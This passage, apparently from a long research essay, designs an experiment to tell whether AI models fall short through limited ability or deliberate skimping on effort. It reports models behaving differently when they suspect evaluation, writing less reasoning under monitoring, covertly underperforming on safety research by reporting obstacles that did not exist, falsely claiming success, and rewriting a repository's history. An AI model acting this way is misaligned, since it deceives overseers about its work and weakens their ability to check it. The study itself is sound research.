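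To test whether a model that gave up less often would also succeed more often, they retrained GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such complaints. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks and the test puzzles had odd numbers. On seven disks, the detected rate of giving up fell from 63 to 34 percent, but accuracy rose only from 3.3 to 6.7 percent, or from one puzzle in 30 to two. As with the 258 type errors, the model tried more often but still nearly always failed.

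Accuracy rose more on a different puzzle, finding the shortest path through a small grid, from 3.3 to 30 percent. But a version trained on all correct solutions, including those with complaints, reached 23.3 percent, so most of that gain did not depend on removing the complaints. Retraining also changes the model, so these results can't show what the original model would have achieved if it had kept going.

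The shrinking that Apple saw in puzzles also appears in maths. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) compared failed attempts at problems of four levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 used 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest, while DeepSeek V4 Pro used 79,100 and 54,800. But across all attempts, including successful ones, Kimi K2.6 wrote slightly more on the hardest problems than on the easiest. In *OckBench* (2025), OpenAI's models generally wrote more as problems got harder, and often wrote at length on problems they almost never solved. Differences in training could easily produce this mixture, whereas a general limit on reasoning should show up more consistently.

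Apple's account still explains the early wrong moves and the failures on short requests. The critics' account explains the failures on impossible puzzles and the runs in which a model wrote that it would not produce the list. The shrinking could reflect either a lack of ability or a trained habit of stopping. None of these studies changed only the incentive to finish an eight-disk puzzle, for example by offering credit for each correct move.

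### The same knowledge asked for in two ways

An earlier design changed the question instead of the reward. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced LazyBench, a set of images with several kinds of question about the same subject. Suppose a model correctly describes a photograph of a man holding an umbrella upside down, but answers "yes" when asked whether the umbrella is the right way up. Describing the picture should be the harder task, so Zhao and colleagues call the failure on the easy question laziness. They found it in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 and several open models.

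They also examined the mistakes that one open model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, made on an established set of questions about images, and attributed about half of them to laziness. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering largely removed the problem.

LazyBench, unlike the type-error experiment, provides evidence that the model was able to succeed. Its correct description shows that it could recognise what the question was about, and the gain from step-by-step reasoning shows that more work led to more right answers.

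The evidence does not establish "laziness," though. A yes-or-no question invites a one-word answer, which leaves the model almost no tokens to reason about what it sees. The model may also tend to say yes. Neither explanation would mean that it held back because the question seemed easy or unimportant. The benchmark is small, and *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* notes that the problem occurs mainly in closed models, whose internals the researchers could not examine. To show that a lack of effort caused the errors, a tester would have to keep the yes-or-no question unchanged, give the model room to reason, and see whether a stronger incentive made it reason more.

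## An experiment that could decide between the explanations

Fan and colleagues varied what each exam question was worth, and the experiment with 258 type errors varied how the work would be graded. Neither experiment reliably measured what the model could do at full effort, so neither could show how much of a failure came from a lack of effort. A single experiment could vary both and add that measurement. An outsider with API access could run most of it for perhaps $20,000.

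### The tasks

The tester first has to rule out changes by the provider. The tester sends every request through the API to the same dated model version, with the same effort setting (say, medium) and system prompt. They run the conditions in random order over the same days, so an unannounced change to the endpoint would affect all conditions alike.

The tasks can be based on the date-conversion job. The tester collects a hundred small programs that print dates in an ambiguous form and makes two versions of each. In the easy version, every file calls the same formatting function. In the hard version, several files build their dates from separate pieces. The two versions have the same subject and about the same length. Because difficulty depends on the model, pilot runs have to confirm that the model being tested needs clearly more work to solve the hard version. A full study would add other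 kinds of work, such as reconciling accounts, because otherwise its results would hold only for dates.

Each program also contains two awkward dates that take about the same work to find and fix. One appears in the program's ordinary output, where anyone who runs it would see the old format, and the other appears only in a yearly report. If the model fixed both equally often at full effort but missed the one in the yearly report more often under ordinary conditions, its effort would depend on what people are likely to see. The two dates swap places in half of the programs, in case one kind is easier to overlook.

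The tester judges whether a run succeeded using a key that lists every place to be changed, and the model must not be able to find that key. When Sun and colleagues removed the version history that contained the official fixes and blocked most of the internet, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on software repairs at xhigh effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent. The model still tried to look up the answer online on 68.2 percent of tasks, compared with 9.1 percent at low effort. A tester who missed the leak would have set the ceiling about 18 points too high and counted the difference as unused effort.

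### One sentence at a time

Every prompt makes the same request. What varies is a sentence of context:

| Comparison | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | The labels go on insulin that nurses give to patients. | The labels go on water that students use for practice. |
| Cost of tokens | Any tokens left over today carry over to tomorrow. | Any tokens left over today expire at midnight tonight. |
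| Expected review | A reviewer will compare every date with a full list. | A reviewer will correct the spelling in every code comment. |

The two versions in each row have the same number of words and nearly the same topic, and neither asks for more or less work. If a version said "this matters, so please be thorough", extra effort would show only that the model follows instructions. Both review sentences mention a reviewer, so they differ only in what the reviewer would catch. The tester should also make the statements about tokens and reviewers true, which is easy to arrange.

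Every program appears in all four combinations of easy or hard and insulin or water. In this factorial design, each run counts towards the comparisons of both difficulty and importance. The design also shows whether importance matters more on hard tasks, as the formula for optimal effort predicts. The sentences about tokens and review go into separate runs on the same programs. These runs always include the sentence about practice water, because a model already working near its ceiling on insulin labels would have little room to do more. A prompt that mentioned insulin, a token balance and a reviewer all at once would also look like a test.

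Lynch's winter-break test showed that one pair of sentences is not enough, so this experiment needs perhaps thirty pairs for each comparison, assigned to the programs at random. Some pairs should be non-medical, such as one that contrasts a bridge inspection with a model railway. A few more pairs should differ only in something irrelevant, such as whether the students practise on Tuesday or Thursday. If those differences change the results as much as mentioning insulin does, the effect can't be attributed to importance.

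A sentence might also have no effect because the model doesn't infer from it how important the task is. In sessions separate from the experiment, the tester can show the model both versions and ask in which one a mistake would do more harm. If the model can't tell, then finding no difference in effort isn't evidence about whether it responds to importance.

### Measuring the ceiling

Models don't always solve the most tasks at their highest effort setting. When Sun and colleagues ran eight models on terminal tasks, every model failed some tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. At xhigh, GPT-5.6-sol solved five tasks it had failed at high, but failed eight it had solved. When the researchers repeated runs four times on another benchmark, such reversals happened about as often as chance would produce. A single run at the highest setting is therefore weak evidence of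 the best a model can do on a task.

Instead, the tester runs each task several times at each of the upper settings, asking the model to be thorough and allowing it plenty of steps. Taking the highest success rate across settings for each task would overstate the ceiling. If a model's true success rate is 60 percent at each of three settings, the best of three sets of ten runs will average 73 percent by luck. To avoid this, the tester can use a first batch of runs to pick one setting for the whole group of tasks, then measure the ceiling on a second batch.

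Half of the ceiling runs use the insulin sentence and half use the water sentence. The two ceilings should be the same. If they differ, the sentence has changed something besides effort, for example by making the request clearer.

### What to record, and what happens after the model stops

For each run, the tester records the number of reasoning tokens, tool calls, files opened and checks made, and whether the run succeeded according to the hidden key. To count checks, Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in each transcript using a list of 120 kinds of behaviour. They then counted steps of three kinds: planning a verification, running one, and confirming that a result matched expectations.

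More checks don't guarantee a better result. In its highest-effort run on one terminal task, GPT-5.6-sol reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the outside evaluator found that it did not. The low-effort run passed. The counts therefore measure effort, and the tester needs the key to see whether that effort helped. The tester should also note whether the final report mentions any work left undone.

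In a random half of the importance runs, the tester sends one more message after the model stops, "Please keep working until you are sure this is complete", and scores the work again. The message goes to both finished and unfinished runs so that the tester can also see how often extra work spoils a correct result. On a task to clean up a code repository, for example, GLM-5.2 passed in a lower-effort run but failed at maximum effort because it rewrote the history and removed something the evaluator required.

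If success rises after the message, the model had stopped too early. If the model keeps working and still fails, the failure is more likely due to limited ability or an earlier mistake that it can't find. Neither result shows why the model stopped.

### Splitting a gap into ability and shortfall

Suppose the experiment produced the following success rates, which are invented:

| Task | Ceiling | Success under ordinary conditions | Shortfall |
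|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, practice water | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Easy, insulin | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Hard, practice water | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Hard, insulin | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.08 |

On the practice labels, success drops from 0.86 on easy tasks to 0.40 on hard ones. It would be easy to conclude that the model gives up on hard work. But the gap has two parts:

gap in success = gap in ceilings + gap in shortfalls

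0.46 = (0.98 − 0.60) + (0.20 − 0.12) = 0.38 + 0.08

Of the 46 points, 38 reflect what the model can do even at full effort. Only 8 are extra shortfall on the hard tasks.

The effect of importance is simpler to work out, because the insulin and water versions are the same task with the same ceiling. The insulin sentence raised success by 9 points on easy tasks and 12 points on hard ones. Differences in ability don't explain these increases, and an error in the ceiling would not change them.

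Whether importance matters more on hard tasks depends on how the gain is measured. The gain in points was larger on hard tasks, but insulin removed a larger share of the shortfall on easy tasks (75 percent, compared with 60 percent on hard ones). The tester has to choose the measure before seeing the data, because otherwise they could pick whichever one supports the conclusion they prefer.

The continuation message can also show how much of the shortfall comes from stopping early. If it raised success on the hard practice labels from 0.40 to 0.54, stopping early would account for 14 of the 20 missing percentage points. The other 6 would come from problems that more time at the end doesn't fix, such as a wrong assumption made at the start.

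### How many runs it takes

To detect a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, each arm (each of the two groups of runs being compared) needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For 0.80 against 0.90, n is about 196.

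Ten runs of the same task are not independent, however, because if the task is unusually hard for the model, most of them will fail. With m runs per task and a correlation ρ between runs of the same task, the required number of runs grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. For ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and each arm needs about 725 runs, or 73 tasks. Using more tasks with fewer repeats reduces the number of runs needed. With two runs per task, the factor is 1.3, and each arm needs about 255 runs, or 128 tasks.

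The figure of 725 is conservative for comparing insulin with water, because both arms use the same programs, so much of the variation between programs cancels out. If the sentence had the same effect on every program, 137 runs per arm would be enough, but nobody knows in advance how much the effect varies.

The 12-point difference in the invented example, 0.40 against 0.52, takes more runs to detect than the difference between 0.80 and 0.90, because rates near one half vary the most. Detecting the 12-point difference takes about 267 independent runs per arm, or just under 1,000 with the same correlation. The design therefore uses a hundred programs, each run ten times in every condition. Six versions of the context and one set of ceiling runs, at two levels of difficulty, make 14,000 runs. These would cost roughly $4,000 to $17,000, based on the $0.27 to $1.24 per repair that Sun and colleagues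 recorded for GPT-5.6-sol. Pilots, continuations and harder tasks would add to the total.

Even with 14,000 runs, the extra shortfall of 8 points on hard tasks could be due to chance, because its 95 percent margin of error would be between 4 and 9 points, depending on how much the shortfall varies between programs. Showing that importance adds 12 points on hard tasks but only 9 on easy ones would take about 5,700 independent runs in each of the four groups. That pattern should be easier to detect in token counts. If a typical run is about 1.6 times longer or shorter than average, 118 independent runs per arm are enough to detect a 20 percent change in length.

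The tester also has to allow for making six comparisons, because importance, token cost and review are each tested on easy and hard tasks. Even if none of these factors had any effect, there would be about a 26 percent chance that at least one comparison came out significant at the 5 percent level. The tester can avoid most of this problem by naming one main comparison in advance, such as insulin against water on hard tasks. Applying a stricter threshold to all six would take about 54 percent more runs.

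### What each explanation predicts

The economising view needs two columns because it covers two possibilities. Training may have made the model brief regardless of the circumstances, or the model may in effect weigh the number of tokens it uses against the value of the result.

| Change | Settings or limited ability | Trained habit of brevity | Weighing cost against value | Skimping where unnoticed |
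|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Lower ceiling, and extra shortfall if the setting is low | Extra shortfall if training charged the same for every token | Extra shortfall, especially on the hardest tasks | Extra shortfall if the hard parts are also hard to check |
| Insulin instead of water | No change | No change | More work, mainly on hard tasks | No change, unless it suggests a stricter review |
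| Unused tokens carry over instead of expiring | No change | Little or no change | Less work | No change |
| Reviewer checks dates instead of spelling | No change | No change | Little change | More work on the dates |
| Awkward date in the yearly report instead of the ordinary output | No change | No change | Little change | More omissions |
| Message to keep working | Gain only if the setting was too low | Gain | Gain, unless the extra work was not worth its cost | Gain, mainly on the yearly report |
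| Training without a length penalty | No change | Smaller shortfall | Smaller shortfall | Little change |

If any of the three context sentences has a clear effect, larger than that of the irrelevant ones, it would refute the view in the first column that settings and ability explain everything. A setting that stays the same can't explain why one sentence about insulin changes how much work the model does. A shortfall alone wouldn't count against that view, because the ordinary runs use a lower setting than the ceiling runs, and a low setting can hurt most on hard problems, as it did for DeepSeek's model.

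If neither insulin nor token balances changed effort on hard tasks, that would refute the idea that models weigh compute against value, provided that the model could say which mistake was worse and had room to improve. The exam study already gives some evidence against that idea. If insulin increased effort but the token balance made no difference, imitation of the training text would be the better explanation.

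The awkward dates are the most important test of whether the model skimps where nobody will notice. That explanation would fail for these tasks if the model missed the yearly report no more often than the ordinary output, and if mentioning a reviewer with a full list of dates made no difference. Finding no effect from the review sentence would not be enough on its own to refute it, because a habit formed in training might depend on the kind of work regardless of what the prompt says about reviewers.

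A trained habit of brevity is the hardest explanation to refute by observing the model's behavior, because it predicts that the model won't respond to any of the sentences. It would be less likely if the model did no better after the message to keep working, or if it left out details that take almost no tokens to include, such as an error message in a final report. A decisive test requires changing the training.

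### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may work harder in every condition, which would hide the differences between them. In a pre-release test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. These findings are from *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), as reported in Chinese by 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

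A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. But if it suspected a test in half of all runs and worked at full effort in those runs, the 12-point effect of insulin would shrink to 6 points, and the tester would need about four times as many runs to detect it.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an AI judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that the company says little or nothing about the effect's size or direction.

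It is not obvious whether models behave better or worse when they suspect a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six OpenAI models, acting as agents, respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

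The model's success depended on what it thought the test was for. It succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8 percent of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Those figures alone could mean that easier cases were also easier to interpret. But Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong objective in other runs moved success strongly in opposite directions.

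The main danger in the effort experiment is therefore that a model guesses what the insulin sentence is for. Each session should contain only one version, so that the model never sees the contrast. The tester can also add a small set of runs in which the prompt states the exercise's purpose, given as testing coding accuracy in some runs and sparing use of tokens in others. If the insulin sentence had the same effect under both stated purposes, the model's guesses about the purpose would probably not be the cause.

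Dropping every run in which the model mentions a test would be a mistake, because the insulin sentence may itself make the model suspect one. The remaining insulin runs would then no longer be comparable with the remaining water runs.

A suspicious model can also treat a cue about importance as a cue about grading. OpenAI found that as capabilities training went on, o3 and its newer models reasoned more about how a task is rewarded, graded or overseen, including in safety tests, capability tests and games. Such a model might take "insulin" to mean that the grader will be strict. To check this, the tester can combine the insulin and water sentences with the reviewer who corrects only spelling. If insulin still leads to more work on the dates than water does, the model is less likely to be working harder because it expects a strict grader.

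Realistic materials make it harder for a model to recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that such awareness can make results look better or worse than real behaviour. Infobae reports that inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction give a test away. Real programs with working tools avoid much of this, although the two planted dates remain a risk. An environment that convinced one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so the tester has to check each new model, for example by asking a fresh copy to tell the test transcripts from ordinary sessions.

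### Context that a model takes as an instruction

No sentence asks for more work, but a model may assume that anyone who mentions insulin wants extra care. That would be a sensible reading of the request, and the model could act on it without saving effort on other tasks. The tester can test this explanation by moving the sentence about insulin from the prompt to an old comment in one of the program's files. If the model still works harder after reading it there, it is less likely to be following an implied request from the user.

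An OpenAI experiment shows how strongly a task's framing can affect the result. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on AI capabilities. The model completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety description and about 16 percent under the capabilities description. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, according to OpenAI statements quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that this was strategic. He suggested a simpler explanation, that the model finds such tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse openly.

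Importance and suspicion can have opposite effects here, and a medical sentence might make a model similarly cautious, which is another reason to include bridges and payrolls. For the same reason, a request to be thorough may not bring out a model's best work in every condition, so the pilot runs should compare several ways of asking.

### Reasoning that nobody can see

In the OpenAI case, the model's written reasoning rarely contained a decision to underperform. Researchers first noticed that the model added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. Some of that behaviour would raise the number of tool calls and so look like extra effort.

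Using fewer tokens also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is under-investing. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that, without any written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. A model like this may write much less on the practice labels and still get them right, which would be economising without under-investment.

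OpenAI found that agents write markedly less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching, so in the review comparison, a reviewer might make a model work more carefully but write less. The tester should therefore rely on files opened, checks and success in that comparison, and treat a drop in reasoning tokens as uninformative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, so written reasoning may become even less useful as evidence.

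### Ceilings that are too low

Suppose a better prompt than the tester's would have raised the ceiling on the hard tasks from 0.60 to 0.75. The shortfall on the hard practice labels would then be 0.35 instead of 0.20. Ability would account for only 23 points of the 46-point gap between easy and hard tasks, and the other 23 would be extra shortfall, nearly three times the original estimate.

The split between ability and shortfall is therefore only as accurate as the ceiling, and the tester should report how it changes under different assumptions. A few runs by a stronger model would at least confirm that the tasks can be solved. The comparisons between context sentences don't depend on the ceiling, so they are a better basis for conclusions about importance or review.

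### Short tests and real use

Greenblatt reports that silent skipping happened mostly late in long sessions, so a fourteen-file job may end before it happens. Some of the programs should therefore be large enough to take hours, or the date job should come at the end of a long session of other work. These longer runs would cost more and fail for more reasons, so the tester could afford fewer of them and would detect only large effects.

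Researchers could also check real logs, but these contain no matched pairs of tasks and no hidden key. Infobae notes that even OpenAI, using its own logs, could only roughly match test cases to real ones in the comparison by Hsu and Arnesen. Outsiders have no access to such logs.

### What only a provider could run

The most direct test of the economising view is to train several copies of one model with a length penalty in the reward and several without, keeping everything else the same. Each group needs several copies because even identical training runs can produce different models. The copies could branch from the same model just before reinforcement learning starts, to save money. Each copy's ceiling should be measured separately, because a length penalty can reduce ability as well as effort.

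If the shortfall shrinks without the penalty, the penalty was causing it. If the insulin sentence still has its effect in copies whose training gave them no reason to save tokens, economising can't be the cause, and imitation or an implied request becomes more likely. Researchers can run this experiment on small open models, as Kleinman and colleagues did in part, but only the companies can run it with the training data, graders and long agent tasks that shaped Claude or GPT.

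A provider could also vary the grader. Half of the copies would train with a grader that often misses skipped work, and half with one that checks everything against a complete list. Training each half with and without the length penalty would give four kinds of model. If models skimp where nobody will notice, the stricter grader should mainly reduce omissions in the yearly report. If they have a habit of saving tokens, removing the penalty should reduce omissions in both places. If both causes contribute, comparing the four kinds of model would show how much each one matters and whether combining them makes the omissions worse.

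Finally, a provider could measure the shortfall in real use. With users' consent, it could raise the effort setting on a small random share of requests and compare outcomes such as whether the code passed its tests and whether the user later had to undo the change. Random assignment would let the provider measure the effect of extra effort separately for important and trivial work. The provider would also have the model's full reasoning and internal activity for every request.
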